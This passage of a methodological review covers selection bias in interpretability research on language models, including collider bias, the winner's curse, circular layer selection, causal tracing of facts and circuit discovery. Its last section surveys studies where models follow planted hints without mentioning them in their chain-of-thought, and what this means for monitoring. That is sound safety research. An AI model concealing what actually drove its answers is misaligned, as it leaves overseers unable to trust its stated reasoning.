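M can also have a PN of zero even when it is the route the model actually took. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a problem with the philosopher David Lewis's simple rule that C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Suppose neuron C makes E fire and also keeps a backup neuron from doing so. Without C, the backup would have made E fire anyway, so under the rule C is not the cause, although it plainly is. Philosophers call this preemption. In the related case of overdetermination, both routes run at once and either alone would have made E fire.

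In a well-studied example, GPT-2 has to finish a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink. The right next word is "Mary", and the model produces it using attention heads called name movers. It also has backup name movers. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how far the model's preference for the right name dropped when they patched each group. The drop was 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups, so a ranking by necessity would put the backups first. They then repeated the test while holding various later components at their original values, so that those components could not compensate. This time the drop was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

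The idea of holding other variables fixed comes from the philosophical literature on actual causation, which concerns what caused one particular event. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) illustrates it with a lender that turns Alice down because she is a woman and never checks her bad credit. Had she been a man, the check would have led to a refusal too, so her gender fails the simple test of whether changing it would change the outcome. It passes once the analysis holds fixed the fact that no credit check failed. Under another definition in the same literature, something is a cause if it is a necessary member of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. This definition also covers overdetermination, since each route to the outcome is a necessary part of its own sufficient set.

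This changes how a researcher should read a low PN. If 100 successes all went through M, but a backup in the model would have produced 70 of them without M, PN is only 0.30. That figure is the right one for judging whether removing M would stop the behaviour, as someone trying to remove a harmful capability might want to know, but it is misleading about how the model produced these 100 answers. Tian and Pearl say that PN and PS are too crude for causes that act through several stages, and that the definition has to include the steps in between.

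Intervening on both routes together can reveal the redundancy. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced a motor region in one hemisphere, its preparatory activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced the region in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Testing one hemisphere at a time would have suggested that neither mattered much. In language models, the number of combinations grows quickly, so *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) could test every subset only because it started from a small, specific group of neurons. It found that more than one group can be sufficient for the same answer.

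Holding a backup fixed can also put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces, where the intervention may work through a normally dormant pathway. Comparing M's frequency across successes avoids that problem, but selecting on the outcome can make unrelated causes look related.

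## How does selecting on the outcome mislead?

### Independent causes that look related

Suppose a model can reach the right answer in two ways. On some prompts an attention head copies the answer from earlier in the text (call this A), and on some the model recalls it from training (B). Each happens on 20% of prompts, independently of the other, and either is enough for success. Out of 100 prompts, the expected counts are:

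| | B present | B absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A present | 4 | 16 |
| A absent | 16 | 64 |

The 64 prompts with neither A nor B fail, and the other 36 succeed. Across all 100 prompts, A occurs 20% of the time whether B is present or absent. Among the successes, A occurs on 20% of the prompts with B but on every prompt without B, because only A could have produced the right answer there. The correlation between A and B is zero in the full set and −0.8 among the successes.

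This is collider bias. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, here success, and selecting on it makes independent causes look related. The pattern is easy to mistake for a mechanism because, among successes, A appears whenever B is missing, as a backup component would. If A were a backup for B, it would be more common on prompts without B across the full set, including failures, and switching B off would make A appear more often. In the example, A stays at 20% in both cases.

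Real mechanisms are less reliable than this, so the bias is weaker but still present. Suppose A and B each produce the right answer only half the time when present, and one prompt in ten succeeds in some other way. Among the successes, A then occurs on 26% of the prompts with B and 58% of those without it.

The bias can also appear among failures. Suppose the right answer requires both A and B, and each occurs independently on 80% of prompts. Every success has both, so no correlation between them can be measured there. But among the 36 failures in every 100 prompts, A is absent whenever B is present, and present on 80% of the prompts where B is absent. A researcher who studied only the model's errors might conclude that A and B compete.

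Pan and Pan (2026) describe such a case in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. A model can get an answer from either its written reasoning or a shortcut. Their detector found no shortcuts in the main experiments, so those results don't show how large collider bias is in practice.

Selecting on success misleads when a researcher looks only at successes to relate A to another cause of success, often the researcher's own intervention. Counting how often A occurs among successes is not itself a mistake.

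### Successes with and without an intervention

Suppose an intervention raises a model's success rate on 100 prompts from 10% to 60% and never turns a success into a failure. The prompts then fall into three groups.

| Type of prompt | Number | Without the intervention | With the intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always succeeds | 10 | Success | Success |
| Helped | 50 | Failure | Success |
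| Never succeeds | 40 | Failure | Failure |

All 10 successes without the intervention come from prompts that always succeed. With the intervention, only 10 of the 60 successes come from such prompts. The other 50 come from harder prompts that the model would have failed without the intervention.

Now suppose a probe can first read the model's answer at layer 10 on the easy prompts that always succeed, and at layer 16 on the other 90. The intervention doesn't change this on any prompt. But the average among successes is layer 10 without the intervention and layer 15 with it, since (10 × 10 + 50 × 16)/60 = 15. This difference arises only because the intervention adds 50 harder prompts to the successes, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the intervention makes the model work out its answer five layers later, perhaps by a different mechanism. Across all 100 prompts, the average is 15.4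 in both conditions.

Pan and Pan give an exact formula for the error that selection introduces. If X is the measurement and Y = 1 means success, then

(average X among successes) − (average X among all cases) = Cov(X, Y) / P(Y = 1),

where Cov is the covariance, which is negative when X tends to be lower in successes. The error is −0.54/0.10 = −5.4 layers without the intervention and −0.24/0.60 = −0.4 layers with it. Subtracting one from the other gives the spurious five layers. Selection does no harm when the measurement is unrelated to success, or when every case succeeds.

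A post-treatment variable is one that the treatment can affect. *Causal Inference* (2017) credits Cochran in 1957 and Rosenbaum in 1984 with showing that adjusting for such a variable as if it were a fixed characteristic generally biases the estimated effect. In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed principal stratification, which sorts cases by what would happen to each under both conditions. *Uncovering Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Pragmatic Gerontology Trials* (2025) lists four strata for a medical trial where the outcome is survival. They match the four types of prompt in the earlier monotonicity example, with survival in place of success. Treatment can't change a person's stratum, so *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats the stratum like a characteristic the person had before the trial, and comparisons within it are fair.

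The fair comparison among survivors uses those who would survive either way. If D¹ and D⁰ record whether a person survives with and without treatment, and X¹ and X⁰ are the later measurements, the effect in that group is

E(X¹ − X⁰ | D¹ = D⁰ = 1).

The same problem arises in studies of wages, which exist only for people with jobs, and in vaccine trials that measure how an infection develops. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) reports Rubin's argument that when survival determines who can be measured, the only scientifically meaningful subgroup effect is the one among people who would survive under either treatment. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) argues that comparing everyone who happened to survive has no defined causal target until the researcher refines the question.

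For language models, the corresponding group is the prompts that succeed both with and without the intervention. But researchers often don't need to restrict the comparison. A failed run still has activations at every layer, whereas a dead patient has no blood pressure, so the researcher in the example could have compared all 100 prompts. Researchers have to restrict the comparison only when the measurement requires a success, as with the reasons a model gives for a correct answer.

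*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) provides a real case. It compares a model before and after training that taught it to abstain more often, using the same 8,139 socially loaded questions. The text accompanying each question doesn't settle it, so the correct response is "unknown". A common measure of bias is the share of answered questions on which the model gives the stereotyped answer.

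| | Before the training | After the training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotyped answers | 1,397 | 535 |
| Counter-stereotyped answers | 223 | 40 |
| Stereotyped share of answered questions | 86.2% | 93.0% |
| Same share, for the 564 questions answered both times | 93.4% | 92.9% |

The share rose by almost seven points because the training removed a larger proportion of the counter-stereotyped answers than of the stereotyped ones, although it removed most of both. The rise makes the model look more inclined to stereotype, but of the 535 stereotyped answers after training, 517 were on questions where the model had already given the stereotyped answer, and only 11 were on questions where it had previously abstained. The last row of the table, derived from Han's question-by-question counts, shows almost no change. These figures leave out 148 unreadable responses from the retrained model.

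Adjusting statistically for a variable that the treatment affects can mislead in the same way. Earlier training to make the model more concise had also reduced how often it included standard warnings in investment guidance, by about 22 percentage points. Han first used a regression to adjust for response length, and the estimated effect of the training changed sign. Because the training itself had shortened the responses, Han dropped that analysis and instead instructed both versions of the model to write to set lengths. The gap was then 3 to 5 points at 400 and 800 characters, and indistinguishable from zero at 100 and 200. Shorter responses are therefore enough to reproduce most of the gap, but this doesn't prove that length caused it in the original comparison. Han's records also aren't enough to confirm which version of the model produced each set of responses in this part of the study.

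### Inflated effects and small samples

Selection also exaggerates effect sizes. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 steering vectors, each of which truly raises the success rate by 5 points. Each measurement has a standard error of 5 points, and the researcher keeps the vectors that measure above two standard errors, or 10 points. About 160 pass, and their average measured effect is 12.6 points. On fresh prompts, the same vectors would average 5. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Larger samples reduce the exaggeration. With four times as many prompts per vector, the standard error is 2.5 points and the cut-off of two standard errors is 5, so about half the vectors pass, with an average measured effect of 7.0.

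When there is no true effect, false findings look larger in small samples than in large ones. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables and kept only the statistically significant correlations. These were roughly 0.5 to 0.75 in size with 15 observations, and 0.2 to 0.25 with 100.

A related error can occur when a model samples its answers at random. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 200 prompts correctly. A researcher runs it once, keeps the 100 or so prompts it failed, and reruns those with a steering vector that has no effect. About half now succeed, so the vector seems to repair 50% of failures. The researcher should also rerun the failed prompts without the vector, because about half would succeed then too. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe the same problem in neuroscience. When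 researchers group neurons by their initial activity, the quiet ones appear to become more active and the active ones quieter, a pattern that noise alone can produce.

Outcome-conditioned controls are also limited because few controls may reach the outcome. In the earlier example of 1,000 random directions, the 90% figure for feature F came from 40 flips and had an interval of about 77% to 96%. With 250 directions, the expected result would be 10 flips, 9 of them with a fall in F. The figure would still be 90%, but the interval would widen to about 60% to 98%. A researcher who tests 50 directions may see no flips. That result is compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 7%, and it leaves no outcome-conditioned controls for comparison.

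Testing more controls narrows the interval, but the number needed grows as the outcome becomes rarer. Collecting 40 flips takes about 1,000 random directions at a flip rate of 4% and about 10,000 at 0.4%. Making the controls stronger also produces more flips, but then they are no longer norm-matched. Even with more controls, any bias in how the researcher chose the tested vector remains.

### Sites chosen because they worked

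Many researchers choose where to intervene in a model by trying every layer and keeping the one with the largest effect. Some layer will look good by chance. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) raises this problem for a scan of 29 layers for the one whose activations best separate true statements from false ones. If the layers were independent and none carried any signal, at least one would pass a test at the 5% level in 77% of scans. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

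Neuroscientists argued over the same practice in 2009. *Personality influences the neural responses to viewing facial expressions of emotion* recounts a critique by Vul and colleagues, who found the published correlations between personality measures and brain activity "puzzlingly high". Researchers had selected the voxels (small volumes of the scanned brain) that passed a threshold in one analysis, then run a second analysis on the same data from those voxels. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls this double dipping and warns that it distorts estimates and invalidates tests unless the results are inherently independent of the selection.

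A simulation published by MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows how the error spreads to other comparisons. The simulated researcher chooses a brain region because it responds more strongly in condition A than in condition D. In the same data, the region also responds significantly more in A than in B (p < 0.01), even though the simulation sets the true difference to zero. The false difference disappears when the researcher uses independent data to choose the region. Statisticians have long complained about such practices. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, cites a warning from Koopmans in 1949 and Breiman's 1992 description of double dipping as "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

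Eftekharizadeh (2026) applies the criticism to language models in *What Would Falsify It?*, testing whether a model that explains its answer reuses the computation that produced the answer. Each multiple-choice question comes with a cue, a statement that an expert chose a particular wrong option. The cue strongly affects the answer, but the model's explanations rarely mention it. To test whether the cue still affects the explanation internally, Eftekharizadeh edits the model's activations along a direction that represents the cue. Eftekharizadeh then measures how far the edit shifts the explanation's next-word probabilities, as a fraction of the shift from changing the cue itself.

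Eftekharizadeh instead picks the layer where the cue is easiest to read from the activations, using 202 development questions, and keeps that layer fixed for a selection set of 298 questions and a test set of 1,616. If a researcher searched for the layer where the edit works and then compared the edit with a control direction at that layer, only the tested direction would have benefited from the search.

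One result changed between the last two sets. In a small Llama model, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the selection set (95% interval 0.0003 to 0.0035) and −0.0006 on the test set (−0.0013 to 0.0001). Eftekharizadeh hadn't chosen the layer by the size of this effect, so the reversal isn't evidence of circular site selection. It does show that a small effect that looks significant on a few hundred prompts can fail to replicate, and searching over dozens of layers gives such effects many more chances to arise.

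Choosing the layer by readability may have led the study to test the wrong place. In two of the models, the chosen layers were layers 2 and 3, close to where the words of the cue enter the model, and information can be easy to read there without being used there. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges this and says that choosing the layer by its causal effect would bias the test instead.

The dilemma may be avoidable, because the bias comes from both chance and unequal search, and fresh prompts remove only the part due to chance. Suppose the tested direction has no special role, but like any direction it has slightly different effects at each of 30 layers, averaging zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. Its effect at its best layer will be about 4 points. This effect is real and will replicate on new prompts, while a random direction added at the same layer will average zero. The tested direction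 appears special only because the search for the best layer didn't include the random direction.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) runs this kind of unequal search before comparing several methods for finding steering vectors. It adds one method's vector at each layer in turn, then selects the block of five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. The paper discloses that this mildly biases the later comparison towards that method.

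### Giving the control the same search

A selection-matched null repeats the whole search on data where there is nothing to find. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) used one in a search for attention heads. The prompts contain 200 symbols, each B or C, and ask the model to choose between two unrelated words. The model's preference between the words shifts with the number of Bs, and the aim was to find heads responsible for that shift. The search ranks all 384 heads in the model, keeps 192, narrows these to 48 by testing each separately, and then builds a set of up to 12. Removing the chosen heads eliminated between 65.5% and 91.6% of the shift, depending on how the symbols were ordered.

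Such a long search might find an impressive set of heads by chance. To check this, Li and colleagues matched each prompt containing many Bs with one containing few, and randomly swapped the labels "many" and "few" within about half the pairs. If the number of Bs made no difference, the swaps wouldn't matter. They did this 99 times, each time rerunning every step of the search on the relabelled data and scoring the heads it found. The score with the true labels was 2.69, and none of the reruns reached it.

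The *p*-value for a test of this kind is

*p* = (1 + number of reruns that match or beat the real score) / (1 + number of reruns),

which gives 1/100 = 0.01. It could not have been lower with 99 reruns. The true chance that a rerun would match the real score could be anything from 0 to 3.7%, at 95% confidence. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses the same method for its layer scan. It randomly swaps the true and false labels within pairs of statements and repeats the scan 200 times. None of the repeats matched the real accuracy, so *p* = 1/201, or about 0.005.

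The method needs enough distinct data to shuffle. Li and colleagues required at least eight different pairs of prompts, and only one of their four symbol orderings had that many. In the other three, the order follows a fixed rule, so there is only one possible prompt for each number of Bs. Swapping the labels on a single pair only reverses the direction of the difference, so the results for those orderings have no selection-matched null.

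A low *p*-value from this test means that the search found more than it would have without a real effect. As Li and colleagues point out, other heads might work too. The shuffled data contain no consistent effect of the number of Bs, so these reruns are unconditioned controls. To find out whether the chosen heads are distinctive among sets that produce the same effect, a researcher would also need to search for other such sets.

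Eftekharizadeh gives the control a similar advantage when constructing the direction. One control direction is fitted the same way as the real one, but with scrambled labels for which option the cue named. In the model with the largest effect, this control reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, even though the real direction clearly beat a random direction drawn to resemble the model's activations. The edits were similar in size, so most of the apparent effect didn't depend on correct labels. Scrambling the labels also changed which options the fit compared with each other, so the test doesn't isolate the cue perfectly.

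### Remedies and their costs

When selection happens after an intervention, the best remedy is usually to run every prompt both with and without the intervention, which sorts the prompts into the types described earlier. In Eftekharizadeh's paired runs, the models chose the wrong option that the cue names about 22% of the time without the cue, and the cue raised this by 64 to 68 points in three models. If the cue never stops a model from choosing the option it names, about a quarter of the answers that seem to follow the cue would have been the same without it.

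Pairing can leave few prompts to compare. In the example where success rises from 10% to 60%, only 10 of the 100 prompts succeed both ways. The researcher can use them to test whether the intervention changes how the model handles prompts it could already answer, but not to study the 50 prompts that the intervention helped, which are often the interesting ones. None of those 50 succeeds without the intervention, so the natural comparison is with other interventions that make the same prompts succeed. If the model samples its answers, each prompt also needs repeated runs.

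When each prompt has only one run, as in logs from a deployed system, the data may give only a range for the effect on prompts that always succeed. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) derives such ranges, called bounds, because the members of this group can't be observed directly. In the layer example, the successes without the intervention average layer 10. If the intervention never does harm, one sixth of the successes with it come from prompts that always succeed, but the data don't show which sixth. The average for that sixth is layer 10 if they are the earliest and layer 16 if they are the latest, so the true effect lies between 0 and 6 layers. This range includes both the correct answer of 0 and the misleading answer of 5. Such bounds are often too wide to settle the question, and this calculation fails if the intervention sometimes does harm.

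Weighting gives a single number but requires a stronger assumption. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 of 100 easy prompts and 30 of 100 hard ones. Easy prompts then make up three quarters of the successes. Counting each easy success 1/0.9 times and each hard success 1/0.3 times restores the original even split. For comparisons within the group that always succeeds, the weight can be a principal score, which estimates how likely a case with given characteristics is to belong to that group. Both approaches require the measured characteristics to capture whatever connects success to the measurement, and neither can recover a type of prompt on which the model never succeeds.

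Pan and Pan could check how well weighting works because they also had results for failed prompts. Their measure of whether a model's answers responded correctly to a changed problem was 7.4 points higher on correctly answered prompts than on all prompts. Weighting by the number of steps in each problem removed only 23% to 34% of that gap, so step count was evidently a poor proxy for whatever links correctness to the measure. A researcher without the failed prompts could not have known how much bias remained.

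The standard remedy for the winner's curse and circular site selection is to choose on one set of prompts and test on another. Splitting the data in half makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) recovers some of the lost power by cross-fitting, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set for choices made on the rest. This is valid only if the selection procedure is stable, meaning that small changes in the data don't alter its result much.

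Some forms of splitting provide less protection. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) divides its examples into even and odd rows and checks whether each effect has the same sign in both halves. Noise would pass that check about half the time. The paper also ranks effects by the smaller of their two values, which is more demanding because noise would have to produce a large value in both halves.

Testing on held-out data doesn't correct a wrong model of how an intervention works. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example where a straight line predicts a treatment's effect well on held-out data. The line implies that the largest dose is best, but its true benefit is zero. Similarly, a researcher who extrapolates from moderate steering strengths to a very high one needs to test the high strength directly.

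Reporting both comparisons takes almost no extra work. Pan and Pan recommend giving the results for the selected cases and for all cases whenever both are available. For the random directions, the report should give both percentages for the fall in F, 90% among flips and 5% overall, and say that conditioning dropped 960 of the 1,000 directions. With an intervention, the researcher should give the number dropped in each condition. In the layer example, conditioning drops 90 of 100 prompts without the intervention and 40 of 100 with it, and that imbalance is a warning that the remaining prompts differ. The remaining prompts can also differ when the numbers are equal. An intervention that repairs 20 prompts and breaks 20 others might leave 50 successes in each condition, with only 30 prompts in common, so the report should also give the number of prompts that succeed in both conditions.

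## What happens when only correctly answered prompts are studied?

Most studies of how a model performs a task begin by discarding the prompts it gets wrong. To study how a model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle, a researcher needs prompts that the model completes with "Seattle", because if it answers "Portland" there is no successful recall to trace. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) states that circuits are worth studying only for behaviour a model reliably shows, and it tests each model only on tasks where the model's accuracy is reasonable.

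The prompts a model answers correctly form an outcome-conditioned set, and researchers usually average their measurements over all of them. The average describes how the model produces right answers only if one mechanism produces them all. But a model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it memorised where the author was born, or because the name looks Swedish, and the filter keeps the prompt in either case.

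### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study to use this filter. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the beginnings of sentences from CounterFact, a collection of facts. They counted a fact as known if the model's continuation contained the right answer before any other capitalised word, and they used the text up to that answer as the test prompt.

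They then ran the model on each prompt in three ways, a method called causal tracing. The first run is normal, and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model loses information about what the sentence describes. The third run repeats the noise but restores one activation to its saved value. The indirect effect of that activation is

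P(right answer, with noise and one activation restored) − P(right answer, with noise).

Over 1,000 known facts, the right answer's average probability was 27.0% in the normal run and 8.5% with noise. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15, about a third of the way through the model, recovered 8.7 of the lost percentage points. To see which part of the layers was responsible, Meng and colleagues separately restored the outputs of the attention heads and of the MLPs, which process each token position on its own, ten layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them at its last token.

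The individual traces varied more than the average suggests. In the prompt about who made "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows". In the prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame". In another trace, nothing in the subject's name was decisive, and the model seemed to rely on the word "performing" in the prompt to guess that the person played the piano. The last two answers may not have required any stored fact about the person.

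### Recall, heuristics and guesses

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) examined the known facts behind this result, 1,209 by their count. They first looked for shortcuts by replacing the subject with a word such as "he" or "it" and checking whether the original answer was still among the model's ten most likely next tokens. When the subject was a person, they also asked the model where the name is common. These checks flagged 510 prompts as likely to rest on heuristics: 335 because of the wording, 155 because of the name and 20 because of both.

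Saynova and colleagues also used Wikipedia page views to estimate which facts the model was likely to have memorised. About 365 prompts had too few views, and 172 of these also failed the other check, so 703 of the 1,209 prompts failed at least one. About 478 passed both, and the rest have no page-view figure. The model may have answered some of the 478 correctly by luck, which they couldn't detect because CounterFact provides only one wording per fact.

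A flag shows that a shortcut was available, but the model may not have used it. A model could have memorised that Giuseppe Angeli was Italian and also be inclined to say so because of his name. However, the flags are consistent with a separate measurement. If an answer depends on the subject, adding noise to the subject should make the answer less likely. The noise made the answer more likely for 22 prompts, 18 of which the wording check had flagged.

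Some of the problem prompts arose because the model generated part of its own test. For example, "Plays the sport of ice" leads to "hockey" whoever the subject is. Eight prompts contain the word "not", including "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the". The model completes this with "French", and the filter counts that answer as correct.

Saynova and colleagues built the PRISM datasets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models to see what causal tracing shows for each way a model reaches an answer. They sorted prompts into four scenarios using three criteria: whether the model is completing a fact at all, whether its answer is stable when the prompt is reworded, and whether the answer is free of detectable shortcuts.

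| Scenario | How they chose the prompts | Example from GPT-2 XL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in the", completed with "singles" |
| Guesswork | Obscure real subjects, with the answer in the model's top three for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in", completed with "Russia" |
| Heuristics recall | Invented subjects, with the same answer in the top three for at least five wordings and one type of shortcut detected | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of", completed with "Ukraine" |
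| Exact fact recall | Better-known real subjects, with the correct answer in the top three for at least five wordings and no shortcut detected | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of", completed with "Singapore" |

They ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts from each scenario and measured what share of the lost probability each restored activation recovered. Only exact recall showed the clear peak in the middle layers at the subject's last token. For ordinary text and guesses, the largest effects were in late layers at the last token of the prompt. For heuristics, no position stood out.

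Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 exact-recall prompts with 340 heuristic ones and 330 guesses, and the peak reappeared. The peak can reappear because the effects in the heuristic and guessed prompts are weaker or occur elsewhere in the model. If restoring one activation recovers 60% of the lost probability on a third of the prompts and nothing on the rest, the average is 20%, which may still be the highest value anywhere in the model. Averaging raw probabilities, as Meng and colleagues did, gives more weight to prompts that the model answers confidently, because they have more probability to lose. When Saynova and colleagues gave every prompt equal weight, the mixture's peak was weaker.

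The original claim therefore holds for exact recall. The absence of the peak in ordinary text strengthens it, since completing such text doesn't require a stored fact about the subject. Saynova and colleagues also say that reproducing the old result with a mixture does not prove that it came from one. Unlike in the original sample, only the exact-recall prompts in their mixture had to have correct answers. Other prompts could have a wrong answer, such as Russia as the origin of Sonar Kollektiv, which comes from Berlin, or no correct answer at all, such as the nationality of an invented person. The experiment shows that an average can look like recall when most of the prompts are something else, but it doesn't show how many of the original 1,209 were.

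A second method, preventing the last token from attending to the subject, also distinguished the scenarios. It lowered the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for ordinary text. Geva and colleagues had earlier reported a drop of about 60% for CounterFact prompts, which would fit a mixture of recall and guesses.

The filters that define exact recall miss some predictions that don't come from memorised facts. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects, such as one linking "Adolphe Trudeau" to Quebec, without triggering any filter. More than half were about capital cities, where the name check doesn't apply. The exact-recall set probably contains some similar cases, although requiring better-known subjects should reduce their number.

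That set is also narrow. For GPT-2 XL, it has 1,322 prompts but only 191 different facts, so 1,000 of these prompts provide much less independent evidence than 1,000 unrelated prompts would. The last token of the prompt also mattered more when the model gave its prediction a low probability, so differences in confidence may explain some of the difference between scenarios.

### One circuit for several mechanisms

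Circuit discovery has the same weakness. The usual methods score each connection between a model's components by its effect on the model's output for each prompt, average the scores over all the prompts, and keep the connections with the highest averages. This produces a single circuit even if the model handles different prompts in different ways.

Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing tasks. One was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, where the prompt lists the object in each of several boxes and the model must name the object in one of them. They kept the top 5% of connections in a Llama model and measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than an empty circuit.

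| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works for the other task. The circuit from the mixture works for both because it combines the two single-task circuits, and 98% of its connections also appear in at least one of them. A circuit's faithfulness has to be compared with that of other circuits, but even a circuit that is more faithful than all of them may contain several mechanisms.

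The same can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of content, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each variant also worked on the other. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. The 7 are the best evidence of different mechanisms, since transfer in one direction could mean that one mechanism includes the other. In a Qwen model, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list scored 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item. But circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants, so changing the prompts doesn't always change the mechanism.

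As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose Data-driven Circuit Discovery, which groups the prompts before looking for circuits. The researcher records which connections contribute most to the output for each prompt, clusters prompts with similar records, and finds one circuit per cluster. When Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks in GPT-2, the method produced seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task.

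Clustering worked less well within tasks. In the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred, between 87% and 100% of the prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The resulting circuits divided clearly along the same lines in 4 of the 7 pairs, whereas random groups showed a boundary in 2. In the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, which someone studying a new task wouldn't know.

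Rai and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms. The same kind of score determines both the clusters and the circuits, so some differences between the circuits are likely from the start. This makes testing each circuit on held-out prompts more informative than checking whether the circuits contain different connections. PRISM avoids this circularity by sorting prompts before any tracing, but the researcher must know in advance which shortcuts to look for.

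### Answers that changed because of a hint

Studies of chain-of-thought faithfulness (as distinct from circuit faithfulness) test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. Pan and Pan reviewed how 18 papers chose the cases they scored. In an analysis of mathematics competition problems, Arcuschin and colleagues kept only correct responses. Tutek and colleagues kept questions that a model answered the same way with and without written reasoning, even if the answer was wrong. Chen and colleagues kept cases in which adding a hint changed the answer to the one the hint suggested. Scores from these papers describe different sets of cases, so they aren't directly comparable.

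Hint studies are common because the researcher knows what was added to the prompt. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, chosen at random from those the model did not pick originally. The study scores only the cases in which the model switches to that option. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses a similar rule for 12 models and defines the faithfulness rate as

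(switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

Models don't all switch their answers on the same questions, so the rates at which two models mention cues can come from different sets of questions. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), for example, found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than other models. The result held after a correction for false positives, but that correction doesn't ensure that the models are compared on the same questions.

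Some switches would have happened even without the hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 150 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 60 of those cases, a faithfulness rate of 40%. If it would also have switched to that answer on 50 of the questions when rerun without the hint, the hint caused only about 100 of the switches. If all 60 mentions are among those 100, the faithfulness rate for switches the hint caused is 60%.

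*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) corrects for this by taking the rate at which a model follows a hint without mentioning it and subtracting the rate at which the model gives the same answer with no hint. In the example, 9% minus 5% is 4%, or 40 questions on which the hint had a concealed effect. The calculation is right only if the model never mentions the hint when it switches by chance. If 20 of the 60 mentions came from chance switches, the hint had a concealed effect on 60 questions, not 40.

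Another approach is to make chance switches rarer. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints that suggest wrong answers, keeps only questions the model answers correctly without the hint, and makes the questions open-ended so that a guess is unlikely to match the hint. Filtering for correct answers also changes what the study measures. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, this filter roughly halved how often models followed complex hints but barely changed how often they followed simple ones, probably because models follow complex hints partly on questions they can't solve alone. The filtered rate is better evidence that the hint overrode an answer the model already had, but it leaves out the questions where a model needs help most.

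Chance switches can be very common when the hint points to the right answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) took problems that a model had got wrong, suggested the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to it without mentioning the hint. One fresh run without the hint solved 59% of these problems. If the randomness in each run is independent, the hint's probability of necessity averages about 0.41. The paper therefore claims only that the sampled answer differed when the hint was present, not that the model could not solve the problem.

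### Thirty-three changed answers and their controls

Even when a hint clearly changes a model's answer, it can be hard to find where in the model this happens. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 398 multiple-choice questions, with and without a claim that a professor favoured a specific wrong option. The model chose that option on 112 questions with the claim. It had answered only 48 of these correctly without the claim, and Li, Ma and colleagues used those 48 as their strict set of changed cases.

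They then patched activations from the run without the claim into the run with it. If *m* is the model's preference for the correct option over the hinted one, measured as the difference between their scores before the model converts them to probabilities, the restoration score is

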